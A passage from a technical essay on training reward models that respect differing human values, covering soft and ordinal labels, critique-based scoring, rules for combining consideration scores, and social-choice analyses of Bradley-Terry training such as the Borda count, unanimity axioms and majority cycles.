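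A developer could also enter the ten votes as ten separate comparisons. The average loss would again be 0.61, and training would push the model toward the same gap. So soft labels improve on majority labels, but not on a full record of the votes. Neither method distinguishes between a choice that all ten raters found difficult and one where seven strict parents were certain of one answer and three lenient parents were certain of the other.

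In *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback*, Liu, Pan and colleagues (2024) tested whether finer labels produce better reward models. Their results are now dated, since their models had only one or two billion parameters. Instead of collecting labels from people, they sampled them from an existing reward model's predictions, using either two levels ("better" and "worse") or more. On RewardBench, a public test with examples from outside the training data, using five levels instead of two raised accuracy from 76.7% to 81.0% for a Llama model and from 82.4% to 85.8% for a Gemma model. On held-out examples from the training dataset, the gain was less than half a percentage point.

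The simulated raters were unusual because their labels were designed to average out to the population's view. To get something similar from real people, Liu and colleagues suggest telling annotators that "slightly better" means 75% of the population would prefer that response. In a project about values, a parent who feels strongly that her son should plan his own work would then have to estimate how many other people agree, instead of recording her own judgement.

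If nobody recorded the strength of a preference, a developer can try to infer it. *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) uses signs such as how quickly a person answered, on the theory that people choose faster when they strongly prefer one option. It compares times only within groups of similar answers, such as those from one annotator, because some people are always slow. In simulations with artificial response times, the method matched an ordinary Bradley-Terry model while using 61% to 83% as much data. Speed seems a risky sign for moral questions, because someone may answer quickly out of habit and take longer over the values they care about most.

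### How the objectives compare

*HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin et al., 2024), by another team at NVIDIA, compared several objectives on the same prompts and responses. Annotators rated each response on five qualities, then said which of two responses was better and by how much. The researchers removed pairs on which annotators differed widely or whose average preference was zero, leaving 6,766 for training. They then trained versions of one Llama model and tested them on RewardBench's 2,985 comparisons.

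| Training objective (2024 results) | RewardBench score |
|---|---|
| Regression on helpfulness only | 93.0 |
| Regression on five qualities | 92.4 |
| Bradley-Terry | 91.5 |
| Bradley-Terry, with $m$ subtracted from the score gap | 91.5 |
| Bradley-Terry, with the loss multiplied by $m$ | 92.7 |
| The same, starting from the helpfulness regression model | 93.7 |
| Writing a justification, then naming the better response | 88.1 |
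| Naming the better response without a justification | 90.0 |

These figures are also historical, and most of the gaps are small. With 2,985 comparisons, each score has a margin of error of about one point, so the table doesn't show that regression is better than Bradley-Terry in general. It does suggest that the strength of a preference is worth recording, because multiplying the loss by $m$ closed most of the gap with regression. Subtracting $m$ from the difference between the two replies' scores didn't help. That version penalises the model unless the scores differ by roughly $m$, which may be too strict. If raters called the preferred reply in the homework pair "much better" ($m = 3$), multiplying would raise the loss from 0.37 to 1.11, while subtracting would raise it to about 2.31.

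The 2025 study comes closer to scoring replies against considerations. Its Bradley-Terry baseline was trained on comparisons of the same prompts and responses, but without principles in the input. The researchers also trained a model that writes out its reasoning before answering "Yes" or "No".

| Test (2025 results, % correct) | Bradley-Terry | Yes or no, with a principle | The same, with written reasoning |
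|---|---|---|---|
| RM-Bench | 78.5 | 83.6 | 86.2 |
| JudgeBench | 68.9 | 76.3 | 81.4 |
| PrincipleBench | 89.5 | 91.6 | 83.8 |

Part of the yes-or-no models' advantage on RM-Bench and JudgeBench comes from the test setup, in which they were given a principle suited to each category and the Bradley-Terry model wasn't. Both tests are mostly about correct answers, and with "accuracy of information" as the only principle, the yes-or-no model without written reasoning still beat the Bradley-Terry model by 3.4 points on RM-Bench and 2 points on JudgeBench.

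Wang and colleagues created PrincipleBench to measure whether a reward model follows a stated principle. It has 487 pairs of responses, and all three annotators agreed that one response in each pair satisfies the principle and the other doesn't. The yes-or-no model got only about ten more pairs right than the Bradley-Terry model, which wasn't given the principle. The difference is probably small because a response that is unclear or repetitive is usually worse overall. Considerations A and B would be a harder test, because the same reply could be good by one and bad by the other.

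### Writing a critique before scoring

A written critique could help a parent understand a score. It may also make the score more accurate, since the model can work through the reply before committing to a number. Ankner, Paul and colleagues (2024), in *Critique-out-Loud Reward Models*, first trained a model to imitate critiques by a much larger language model. They then replaced those critiques with the smaller model's own, because it would have no others once in use, and trained it to produce a score from the prompt, the response and the critique. The loss for this last stage is

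$$L = L_{\text{comparison}} + \lambda L_{\text{critique}}$$

The first term is the Bradley-Terry loss, the second measures how well the model predicts the words of the critiques, and $\lambda$ sets the balance between them. On RewardBench, critiques raised accuracy by 4.65 points for a model with 8 billion parameters and by 5.84 points for one with 70 billion. The larger language model had also chosen the preferred responses, so no human judged the training data behind this 2024 result.

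In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, by contrast, a model that learned to write people's justifications before naming the better response did worse than one that only named it. The results may differ because Ankner and colleagues kept a separate numerical output and trained it on comparisons, while the justification model had to state its verdict in words.

The model that wrote out its reasoning also scored lower on PrincipleBench in 2025. The researchers suspect that reasoning models, which are trained mainly on mathematics and code, give too much weight to correctness. That model was also built on a different and smaller language model, so the reasoning may not have caused the lower score.

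Speed is another reason to start without critiques. Scoring one reply on three cards with four policies each takes 12 judgements. A model that scores without critiques takes under 0.1 seconds per judgement, or less than 1.2 seconds for all 12. The models that reason in writing took more than 10 seconds per test item, so 12 judgements would take over two minutes. A developer could train the fast model for everyday scoring and ask for critiques only when someone disputes a score. Those critiques would explain how a model might judge the reply, but not necessarily why it got its original score.

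Some models also compare several replies in one input, so the order of the replies can affect the result. Wang and colleagues found that the *RewardAnything* model picked the better reply in 77.1% of JudgeBench pairs when that reply came first and 65.1% when it came second. Scoring each reply on its own avoids this order effect.

Written reasons might be more useful if they came from the people whose values the model should follow. *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) reports that personal reward models built from structured conversations averaged 65% accuracy, against 53% for a baseline, but only nine people took part.

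### Combining the scores

A model that scores each consideration separately still needs a rule for combining the scores. Suppose the consideration set contains A, B and C, and one reply has adherence scores of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.2. This reply sets clear rules and helps the parent understand the boy, but gives him almost no responsibility. Another reply scores 0.6 on all three.

| Rule | 0.9, 0.9, 0.2 | 0.6, 0.6, 0.6 |
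|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| Minimum | 0.20 | 0.60 |
| Geometric mean (cube root of the product) | 0.55 | 0.60 |

The mean ranks the uneven reply higher, because its strength on A and B makes up for its weakness on C. The minimum ranks the even one higher. If participants meant the set as a list of things that every reply should do, the minimum is closer to their intention, but it depends only on the weakest score, so it would rate 0.9, 0.9 and 0.2 the same as 0.2, 0.2 and 0.2. The geometric mean still penalises a serious failure, but it also takes the other scores into account.

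The minimum is also sensitive to errors. Suppose a reply deserves 0.6 on all three considerations, and each score is equally likely to be 0.1 too high or 0.1 too low. The mean still averages 0.6, but the minimum averages about 0.53, because it is 0.5 unless all three scores are too high. The uneven reply's minimum would still average 0.2, because its score for C is always the lowest. Errors shrink the gap between the two replies, and could reverse their order if the scores were closer.

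Developers should also check whether they are combining raw scores or probabilities. The NVIDIA model's raw score is a difference of logarithms and has no upper limit. A probability of 0.9 becomes 2.20, 0.99 becomes 4.60 and 0.2 becomes −1.39. Averaging raw scores would let extreme confidence about one consideration outweigh a clear failure on another. Converting them back to probabilities before averaging keeps every score between 0 and 1.

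A weighted sum would let some considerations count for more. *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (2026) scores each response on six moral foundations, such as care, loyalty and authority, and adds up the scores with weights fitted to each annotator. With a moral graph, the considerations change from prompt to prompt, so weights learned for one set may not carry over to another. The links don't supply weights, since they show which value is wiser but not by how much. The choice between the mean and the minimum is partly moral, and participants have as good a claim to make it as the developer. A developer could show them pairs like the two replies above and use the rule that best predicts which reply they prefer.

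### Keeping the test data separate

To find out whether training worked, the developer needs examples that played no part in it. The developer should hold out whole prompts, along with reworded versions of them, rather than random rows from the table. If one reply to the homework prompt is in the training data and another is in the test data, the model can do well by remembering what raters liked for that prompt.

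The same problem arises with values and people. If card C appears in both the training and test sets, a good result doesn't show that the model can apply a new card, and applying new cards is the main reason to include the card's text in the input. The developer should hold out entire cards, including all their attentional policies, along with any near-copies of those cards that the merging step missed. Holding out raters shows whether the model has learned how people in general judge adherence, or only the habits of the people who labelled the training data. If a rater also helped build the moral graph, the developer would have to rebuild the graph without that person's cards and votes to test how well it serves someone who didn't take part.

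Holding out prompts, cards and raters together uses up data quickly. Suppose a developer has 32,000 judgements, spread evenly over prompts, cards and raters, and holds out a fifth of each. Only $0.8^3 \approx 51\%$ of the judgements, about 16,400, involve no held-out prompt, card or rater and can be used for training. Only $0.2^3 = 0.8\%$, or 256, involve a new prompt, a new card and a new rater. The developer can use the other 15,000 or so to find out which kind of novelty lowers accuracy. If accuracy is 85% on new prompts and 65% on new cards, for example, the developer should retrain after adding cards instead of relying on the model to generalise to them.

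The developer also needs a separate validation set for decisions such as when to stop training and how to set $\lambda$. If the developer used the final test data for those choices, the test result would overstate the model's performance on new data.

### WiseLLama-8B and the missing reward model

The Meaning Alignment Institute trained WiseLLama-8B on synthetic conversations that began with harmful, heavy or exploratory user questions. The institute used these conversations for supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate example replies, and for direct preference optimisation (DPO).

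DPO uses the Bradley-Terry loss, with this quantity in place of a reward model's score:

$$r(x, y) = \beta \ln \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

Here $\pi(y \mid x)$ is the probability the policy gives the reply, $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$ is the probability the model gave it before DPO, and $\beta$ is a constant. Training increases the ratio $\pi(y \mid x) / \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$ for preferred replies relative to the replies they beat. A developer could use this formula to score replies with WiseLLama-8B, but the scores would reflect the synthetic preference pairs, not the judgements of a crowd.

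WiseLLama-8B also learned to mark parts of its replies with tags that name the type of situation and the attentional policy behind the passage. In the model card's example, a sentence about the thrill of extreme sports has a tag about feeling fully alive and present in the moment. Tags make a reply easier to question because a reader can check whether each passage fits its tag. The model card goes too far in presenting them as showing how the model makes decisions. The model writes the tags along with the rest of the reply, so a tag could be a plausible label for a sentence it would have written anyway. A developer could train a yes-or-no reward model on tagged passages, but would also need passages that fail to carry out their attentional policies.

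The release includes very little about crowd data. Its values came from a prompt chain, and the model card mentions neither a moral graph nor any test with users. The card warns that the model's understanding of values rests on synthetic data and may not match real ethical considerations. In *Wise AI*, a funding proposal that appears to describe the same project, Klingefjord planned an academic paper and an evaluation by crowd workers. The final report on the proposal's page gives no results and says only that other sources had covered the funding. The model card says that no paper accompanies the model.

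In their 2024 paper, Klingefjord and colleagues said they were fine-tuning a model on a new, larger moral graph and would soon know whether users preferred that model. As of October 2026, nobody appears to have published the result, or a reward model trained on any moral graph. The NVIDIA work shows that the training step is feasible with short principles about quality. A first experiment could use the existing 85 cards and label a few thousand replies against their attentional policies. It could then compare a yes-or-no model that takes the policy as input with a Bradley-Terry model trained on preferences between the same replies.

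## What one pooled score does to disagreement

When a developer fits one reward model to many people's comparisons, each comparison acts as a vote for one response over another, and the fitted scores rank the responses. A developer who minimises the Bradley-Terry loss has therefore adopted a voting rule, even if nobody on the project chose one. Developers can identify and test that rule using social choice theory, the mathematical study of how groups turn individual preferences into decisions.

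### The Borda count

Suppose 100 parents compare three replies to the homework prompt. Reply x gives a strict timetable with penalties, reply y suggests that the parent and the boy set rules together, and reply z leaves the homework entirely to him. The letters stand for replies here, unlike in the earlier formulas. Sixty parents rank the replies x, y, z from best to worst, and forty rank them y, z, x. So 60% prefer x to y, 60% prefer x to z, and everyone prefers y to z.

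If the parents compare all three pairs equally often, scores of about 1.24 for x, 1.55 for y and 0 for z minimize the Bradley-Terry loss. Reply y gets the highest score, although 60% of the parents prefer x to y.

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, explain why this happens. Write $P_{ij}$ for the share of people who prefer reply $i$ to reply $j$, and $r_i$ for the score of reply $i$. When the loss is at its lowest, every reply satisfies

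$$\sum_{j \neq i} \sigma(r_i - r_j) = \sum_{j \neq i} P_{ij}$$

The left side adds up the shares of the vote that the model predicts for the reply against each of the others, and the right side adds up the actual shares. The equation only requires these totals to match, so the model can still be wrong about individual pairs. For x, it predicts 42% of the vote against y and 78% against z. The actual share is 60% in both cases, so both totals are 120% and the equation holds.

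A reply with a larger total needs a higher score, so the scores rank the replies by average vote share: 70% for y, 60% for x and 20% for z. Ranking candidates by this average is a voting rule called the Borda count.

For this result, Siththaranjan and colleagues assume unlimited data, pairs chosen uniformly at random, and a model that can give each response any score. Halpern and colleagues allow some responses to appear more often than others, provided that both responses in a pair are drawn independently from the same distribution. The Borda count then measures how often people prefer a response to a random draw from that distribution. Real reward models learn from limited data and use the same weights for every prompt, so they follow the Borda count only approximately.

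### How the choice of pairs decides the winner

Now suppose the parents hold the same opinions, but nobody compares y with z. The model can match the two remaining vote shares exactly by scoring x at 0.41 and the others at 0. Reply x wins, and y ties with z even though every parent prefers y to z. Reply y overtakes x once people compare y with z more than a third as often as each of the other two pairs.

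Developers often use a language model to generate the responses being compared, so the model's habits can influence the result. If both replies in each pair are independent draws from one model, y wins when replies like z make up more than a fifth of the model's output, and x wins when they make up less. Rewording z several times could therefore help y. Halpern and colleagues consider near-copies a particular problem for language models, which can express the same answer in many ways.

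Cleaning the data by replacing split votes with the majority's choice before training can also change the winner. Halpern and colleagues note that many prominent projects do this. It amounts to using the Copeland rule, which ranks responses by how many others they beat in a majority vote. Here x beats both other responses and comes first.

Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that voters can also change a Borda count's result in their favor by misreporting their preferences. If half of x's supporters falsely claim to prefer z to y, x wins.

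| What happens to the comparisons | Score of x | Score of y | Score of z | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parents compare all pairs equally often | 1.24 | 1.55 | 0 | y |
| Nobody compares y with z | 0.41 | 0 | 0 | x |
| The developer keeps only majority verdicts | Highest | Middle | Lowest | x |
| Half of x's supporters claim to prefer z to y | 0.69 | 0.55 | 0 | x |

The third row has no numbers because the loss for majority labels has no minimum. In the fourth row, just over a third of x's supporters would have been enough. Paid raters who see a few random pairs would struggle to plan this because they don't know which replies are close rivals. An organised group could do it more easily in a public exercise where everyone sees the same replies.

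### Strength of feeling

Comparisons also leave out how much people care. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a company that trains a college admissions chatbot on its customers' feedback. Most customers have high incomes and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. Training on their comparisons makes the chatbot mention the grant less often, which slightly improves the service for most users but could deprive poorer students of their best chance of affording college.

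The Borda count depends on where each person ranks a response. A reply that a parent considers essential gets no more credit than one she ranks equally high but hardly cares about. This has some advantages, because a method that gave full weight to how strongly people feel could let a small group with extreme views control the model, as Siththaranjan and colleagues acknowledge.

The learned scores rank responses by average benefit if people's individual departures from the average opinion are independent and follow the same distribution for every response. Ordinary mistakes in judging responses might meet this condition, but disputes about values usually don't, because people may agree about one response and be deeply divided over another. In general, no method that uses only people's comparisons of responses can always recover the order of average benefit, even with unlimited data.

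Suppose 60 of 100 parents value reply x at 0.6 and reply y at 0.5, while the other 40 value x at 0 and y at 1. The average value is 0.36 for x and 0.70 for y. If the 60 instead value x at 1 and y at 0, and the 40 value x at 0.4 and y at 0.5, the averages are 0.76 for x and 0.20 for y. If everyone always chooses the reply they value more, x wins 60 to 40 in both cases, so no rule based only on these votes can pick the reply with the higher average value both times.

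Researchers measure the possible loss by distortion. They divide the highest average value that any policy could achieve by the average value of the policy that a rule selects. Different populations could have given the same comparisons, so the distortion is the largest ratio among all of those populations. A distortion of 2 means that the selected policy could be providing only half of the possible value.

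Halpern and colleagues report bounds on distortion that Gölz and colleagues derived. The bounds assume that each person's values lie between 0 and 1, and that people choose according to a Bradley-Terry model that multiplies the difference between two values by a number $\eta$. A higher $\eta$ makes choices more consistent. With $\eta = 5$, a person who values one response at 1 and another at 0 chooses the first 99.3% of the time.

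If a policy always gives the response with the highest Bradley-Terry score, its worst-case distortion grows at least linearly and at most quadratically in $\eta$ for large $\eta$. The problem gets worse when people choose more consistently, because someone with a slight preference then answers almost exactly like someone with a strong one. When each person makes one comparison, no rule can guarantee a distortion below about $\eta/2$ for large $\eta$. A method that chooses among responses at random, with suitable probabilities, reaches that limit.

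### Scores that contradict a unanimous preference

The Borda count respects unanimity. If everyone prefers y to z, y has a higher average vote share and therefore a higher score. This guarantee can fail when the reward model cannot give every response its own score.

*Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2024) studied this with linear reward models. Such a model represents each response as a list of numbers, called features, and scores it by multiplying each feature by a weight and adding the results. Developers can build one by training only a final layer on top of a language model's fixed internal representation of the response.

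Ge and colleagues tested two conditions, or axioms. Pareto optimality requires that if everyone prefers one response to another, the preferred response gets the higher score. Pairwise majority consistency requires that if some ranking agrees with the majority on every pair, and the model can produce that ranking, the scores follow it.

The homework example violates majority consistency even when the model isn't restricted to being linear. The ranking x, y, z agrees with the majority on every pair, but comparing each pair equally often gives y, x, z. For linear models, Ge and colleagues proved that minimising the Bradley-Terry loss, or any loss from a broad family of convex functions, can violate both axioms even if the developer has every voter's complete ranking.

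A reward model can learn the opposite of what everyone prefers. *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (Hollender and Kraiczy, 2026) explains how, using a single voter and a limit on the size of the model's weights. In an example that follows this construction, the voter gives the first feature a weight of 0.5 and the second a weight of 1, and the squares of the reward model's two weights must add up to 1.

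| Response | Features | Voter's value | Learned score |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | (1, 0) | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| b | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| c | (−0.1, 0.1) | 0.05 | −0.09 |

The voter prefers c to b, but the model scores b higher. Response a is far from both of the others, so the model can reduce its loss most by separating a from them. It does this by putting almost all of its weight on the first feature, which pushes c below b. Correcting the order of b and c would increase the loss on the two comparisons with a by more than it would reduce the loss on the comparison between b and c.

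When voters disagree, their disagreement keeps the weights small without the developer having to set a limit on them. A large gap between two responses' scores lowers the loss for voters who prefer the higher-scoring response, but raises it for those who prefer the other. Ge and colleagues' proof uses three responses that two groups rank in opposite orders, and adds a near-copy of each. Both groups prefer the copy of one response to the original, but this comparison affects the loss so little that the model gets it wrong. Nasipuri, Chowdhury and Roy (2026), in *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment*, found an incorrect value in the published proof but say it can be corrected without changing the result.

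Ge and colleagues showed that training linear models on majority verdicts restores majority consistency, but that every linear rule that uses only these verdicts can still contradict a unanimous preference.

Unanimity can still fail when the model is more flexible. Hollender and Kraiczy proved this for scores that are polynomials of any fixed degree, and for scores from a neural network with one hidden layer of any fixed width from two upwards and suitable limits on its parameters. But the examples need more responses as the model becomes more flexible. For polynomials of degree $d$, their construction uses $d(d+1)+2$ responses, which is 4 for a linear model and 32 for degree 5. The responses also need to be in carefully chosen positions.

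Under suitable assumptions, a linear model satisfies unanimity if the comparisons have equal length and point equally often in every direction of the feature space. Even then, it can violate majority consistency. Comparisons between responses sampled from a language model are unlikely to be spread so evenly, but the result suggests that a developer could reduce violations of unanimity by choosing or reweighting comparisons.

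### When a linear model can satisfy the axioms

In October 2026, Nasipuri and colleagues asked when a linear model can satisfy these axioms. Suppose the only feature of a homework reply is its firmness, which is 0 for z, 1 for y and 2 for x. A positive weight on firmness gives the ranking x, y, z, and a negative weight gives z, y, x. The other four rankings are impossible, so y can never come first. When parents with the original preferences compare all pairs equally often, the best linear model gives x a score of 1.15, y 0.58 and z 0, so using this feature changes the winner from y to x.

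The same idea gives a general test. Each preference that the scores must respect has a feature difference, which is the preferred response's features minus the other response's. If one or more of these differences, with repeats allowed, add up to zero, no linear model can respect all the preferences. For example, if everyone ranks y above both x and z, the differences are −1 (y minus x) and 1 (y minus z), which sum to 0. The first preference requires a negative weight on firmness, and the second requires a positive one.

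Nasipuri and colleagues measure how far a set of preferences is from being linear by adding a separate correction to each response's score and finding the smallest total correction that satisfies the axioms. If y's score gets a correction of slightly more than 1, y can come first. Each correction belongs to one response, so the corrections can't be used on new responses. They therefore developed a method that also penalises the linear part for comparisons it gets wrong. On a real dataset of deliberations that records each annotator's labels, this linear part had 16.12% fewer violations than a linear Bradley-Terry model. Violations therefore do occur in real data, and most of them remained under the new method.

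### Cycles and richer representations

Sometimes no set of scores can agree with every majority. Suppose two thirds of people prefer reply x to y, two thirds prefer y to z, and two thirds prefer z to x. As with values, this can happen even if each person's ranking is consistent. To predict two thirds for a pair, a Bradley-Terry model needs a gap of $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$ between the two scores. The three gaps would add up to about 2.08, but score differences around a cycle always add up to zero. The best fit gives all three replies the same score, which makes the group appear indifferent.

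*The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (Dong, Yu and Poupart, 2026) cites a result that the chance of a cycle approaches certainty exponentially fast as the number of annotators grows. That can't be right for a small, fixed set of responses. If annotators rank three responses completely at random, the chance of a majority cycle is 5.6% with three annotators and levels off at about 8.8% with very many. A cycle becomes almost certain only as the number of responses grows. Thirty responses can be split into ten groups of three, so with many annotators ranking at random, the chance of at least one cycle is at least 60%. With 100 responses, it is above 95%.

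Real people don't rank responses at random, and shared opinions make cycles less likely. Suppose every parent has a preferred level of firmness and likes a reply less the further it is from that level in either direction. Then majority preferences can't form a cycle.

Dong and colleagues also studied how a reward model's representation of responses affects this problem. They divide the avoidable loss into embedding loss and agreement cost. Embedding loss comes from treating different responses as the same. Agreement cost comes from preferences that no single set of scores can match, even when the model can tell the responses apart. A more detailed representation tends to reduce embedding loss, but it can expose more cycles and raise the agreement cost.

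Suppose the model can't distinguish x from z in the cycle above. It must then give them the same score, although two thirds of people prefer z, and all of the avoidable loss is embedding loss. If the model can distinguish all three replies, all of the avoidable loss is agreement cost. This loss is about 0.057 per comparison in both cases.

Dong and colleagues tested this on synthetic data and on preferences about jokes, sushi and chatbot answers. As the representation became more detailed, embedding loss fell and agreement cost rose, and the total was often lowest at an intermediate level of detail. If the extra features only add information, a model can ignore them and produce the same scores as before, so the best possible fit gets no worse. A worse total would then have to come from limited data, imperfect training or restrictions on the scores. A developer can test several levels of detail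 on held-out comparisons, but a better fit will not resolve the disagreement behind a cycle.

### How serious are these results?

The Borda count is a reasonable choice in some cases. In the homework example, every parent ranks y first or second, while 40% rank x last. Many people would consider y the fairer answer for a model that everybody uses, even though y loses a direct vote against x. Halpern and colleagues say the Borda count favours widely acceptable responses over divisive ones. The usual objection is that it also favours bland responses. A reply with a few general tips could beat one that many parents would find far more useful but others would dislike.

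This defence applies only if the developer gets the Borda count. Uneven comparisons, majority labels or a narrow set of features can each put x first. Someone who wants the compromise reply would have to check for all three, and ordinary accuracy figures don't show which voting rule a model follows.

The results on unanimity are less worrying for large reward models than they first appear, partly because the linear theory keeps the representation fixed, while developers often train it together with the final layer. Halpern and colleagues call the linear model an analytically convenient special case, and Ge and colleagues describe their results as theoretical. Complete agreement among many raters is probably rare, and no one has shown how often large reward models contradict it. A developer could measure this by collecting pairs on which a large group of raters all agree and counting how many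 the model orders wrongly.

Distortion bounds describe the worst population that fits the data, and a typical population may lose much less. Cycles may also be uncommon when people differ mainly along one dimension, such as firmness. But the choice of voting rule can matter even when disagreement is mild. The parents in the homework example differ in firmness and their preferences form no cycle, yet the Borda count still gives a different result from majority vote.

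### What changes with adherence labels

Suppose the developer asks parents how well each reply carries out a stated consideration, instead of which reply they prefer. For A (set firm rules), all 100 parents might rank x first, y second and z third. The 40 who dislike x can agree with this ranking without endorsing x. For B (understand why the child refuses), all 100 might rank y above x. The labels would then contain no 60 to 40 split for the model to average.

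The split would appear earlier, when participants decide whether A or B belongs in the consideration set. Halpern and colleagues make a similar point about Constitutional AI, where choosing the principles already combines people's preferences, and someone must still decide what to do when principles conflict. A moral graph also has a voting rule, PageRank or another, and its own problems with cycles. If A wins, the parents who favour B still lose, as they could have before, but they can at least see which decision went against them.

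Values can conflict again during training. Hollender and Kraiczy treat each written principle as a voter that prefers whichever response follows it better. Their results therefore apply if a developer fits one score to comparisons made under both B and C (help the child take responsibility) and the score doesn't take the consideration as an input. One reply could then be better than another on both considerations and still get a lower score. If the developer instead scores B and C separately, and both scores correctly rank one reply higher, combining them by mean or minimum will also rank it higher.

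An experiment by Siththaranjan and colleagues shows what can happen when a model has no information about which question a rater was answering. They used a public dataset from Anthropic in which half of the comparisons are about helpfulness and half are about avoiding harm. They trained ordinary reward models on each half and on the whole dataset, then tested them on pairs of responses to "jailbreaks", which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. In each pair, one response was safe and the other was harmful.

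| Training comparisons | Harmful response scored higher | Agreement with people on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Avoiding harm only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both, without saying which | 25.1% | 68.2% |

The combined model kept most of its accuracy on helpfulness but scored the harmful response higher about seven times as often as the model trained only on avoiding harm. Including the consideration in the input would identify which question each label answers, but not how each rater understood that question. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that raters may interpret the same instructions differently.

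Consideration C could easily cause this problem. Some parents may think that a strict timetable teaches responsibility because the boy faces consequences when he breaks it. Others may think he can learn responsibility only by making his own plan. If 60% rank the replies x, y, z for how well they carry out C and 40% rank them y, z, x, the rankings are the same as in the original example. A Bradley-Terry model would put y first if raters compare all pairs equally often, and x first if nobody compares y with z.

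Yes-or-no labels avoid the dependence on pairs. If a share $s$ of raters say that a reply meets C, and the model can give each reply its own score, the best-fitting score is $\ln\frac{s}{1-s}$. If 60% say yes for x and 90% say yes for y, the scores are 0.41 and 2.20, whatever other replies the raters saw, and the scores can't form a cycle. This method is still a vote, close to approval voting, in which people can support as many candidates as they like. It also requires similar groups of raters to judge each reply. If mostly strict parents judged x and mostly lenient parents judged y, the scores would partly reflect who did the judging.

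More precise attentional policies would leave less room for interpretation. Raters are likely to agree on whether a reply names a homework decision that the boy makes himself, even if they disagree about whether such decisions teach responsibility. But someone has to choose which policies count as carrying out C, and that choice can revive the dispute over values. To check for this, a developer can ask raters which consideration they would have chosen, then compare their labels for the same replies. If supporters of A usually say that the timetable meets C and supporters of B usually say that it doesn't, their disagreement over values has probably affected their labels.

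## Ways to keep disagreement in the reward model

If supporters of A and supporters of B label the same replies differently, a developer can preserve that disagreement in the reward model instead of averaging the labels. Methods range from adding one term to the loss to training a separate reward model for every person. Most need either several judgements of the same pair or a record of who made each judgement, which a pooled dataset lacks.

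### Margins for contested pairs

The smallest change makes the gap between two scores depend on how far people agree. Padmakumar, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond the Binary*, did this for datasets in which only one person had judged each pair. They had a language model judge every pair ten times. If $v$ of the $n$ votes go to one response, the margin is

$$m = \frac{|v - n/2|}{n/2}$$

Ten votes for the same response give a margin of 1, a 7 to 3 split gives 0.4 and an even split gives 0. The loss then subtracts the margin from the gap between the scores:

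$$L = -\ln \sigma(r_w - r_l - m)$$

Suppose two homework replies have scores 0.8 apart. Training pushes the scores further apart with a strength of 0.55 if the votes were unanimous, 0.40 if they split 7 to 3, and 0.31 if they split evenly. Contested pairs therefore tend to end up closer together than agreed ones. But the push never stops, even when the votes split evenly, whereas with a soft label the loss is lowest at a particular gap.

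The formula also doesn't account for which reply the votes favored. If the human rater chose the timetable and all ten synthetic voters chose the other reply, the margin is still 1, and training pushes hardest for the reply that no synthetic voter chose. Letting the margin go negative in such cases would fix this.

To test the method, three people estimated how many of ten people would prefer each response in 150 pairs. The correlation between the model's predictions and these estimates rose from 0.57 to 0.63 for prompts with several acceptable answers and stayed at 0.80 for prompts with one correct answer. The correlation rose most on pairs from PRISM, from 0.47 to 0.66, but there were only 25 of these, and it fell slightly on two of the other five sources.

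The method takes ten calls to a language model per pair and needs no new participants. However, ten samples from one model show how uncertain that model is, which may have little to do with how people differ. Padmakumar and colleagues acknowledge that the evidence is mixed on whether language models can reproduce human variety. A developer who has several real votes per pair can use them directly as soft labels.

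### Predicting a spread of scores

A reward model can also predict how widely people's scores for a reply vary. Siththaranjan and colleagues proposed this for data in which nobody recorded who was judging or by what standard. In the simplest version, the model gives each reply a mean $\mu$ and a standard deviation $s$, and the chance that a random rater prefers the first reply is

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu_1 - \mu_2}{\sqrt{s_1^2 + s_2^2}}\right)$$

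where $\Phi(t)$ is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below $t$.

A developer can use the spread of scores to choose more cautiously. Suppose 60 of 100 parents would score the strict timetable at 0.9 and the other 40 at 0.1, while everyone would score a jointly agreed plan at 0.55. The timetable has the higher mean, 0.58, but the plan has the higher score at the 20th percentile, 0.55 compared with 0.1. Siththaranjan and colleagues used a cautious rule of this kind to make harmful answers to jailbreaks less likely to outscore safe ones.

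A single bell curve fits the timetable's scores badly because it peaks near 0.58, a score no parent gave. *Diffusion Reward Models* (2026) found that human ratings often cluster this way. Its model can predict distributions with several peaks, and did so more often when people disagreed more strongly about an example.

Comparisons may not contain enough information to estimate the spread of people's scores for each reply. If 60% of people prefer one reply, the two mean scores could be close together with little disagreement, or far apart with a lot. Each pair gives only one percentage, but the model has to estimate two means and two standard deviations. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) treats this as a basic problem with bell-curve models and addresses it by adding coarse labels of each response's quality. Yes-or-no adherence labels could help in a similar way.

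The simple version needs little extra computation, since the model outputs only one more number. But a distribution doesn't show who holds which view, and the developer must still choose a rule, such as the mean or the 20th percentile. *Hidden Consensus* (2026) makes the related criticism that a method can model diversity and still reduce several acceptable answers to one target.

### A model for each group

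If people fall into a few camps, a developer can train one reward model per camp. *MaxMin-RLHF* (2024) describes how to do this without knowing the camps in advance. Training starts with several reward models. The algorithm assigns each person to the model that best predicts their choices, retrains each model on the people assigned to it, and repeats both steps until the assignments settle. The policy $\pi$ then has to serve the group that it currently serves worst:

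$$\max_{\pi}\ \min_{u}\ \Big( \mathbb{E}\big[r_u(x, y)\big] - \beta D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) \Big)$$

Here $r_u$ is the reward model for group $u$, and the last term is a penalty for moving away from the original language model.

The researchers first measured how a single reward model treats a minority, using GPT-4 to simulate two groups of annotators with different tastes.

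| Ratio of the groups | Accuracy for the first group | Accuracy for the second group |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 1 | 66.8% | 70.4% |
| 2 to 1 | 72.8% | 48.8% |
| 6 to 1 | 72.4% | 45.2% |
| 10 to 1 | 71.6% | 42.0% |

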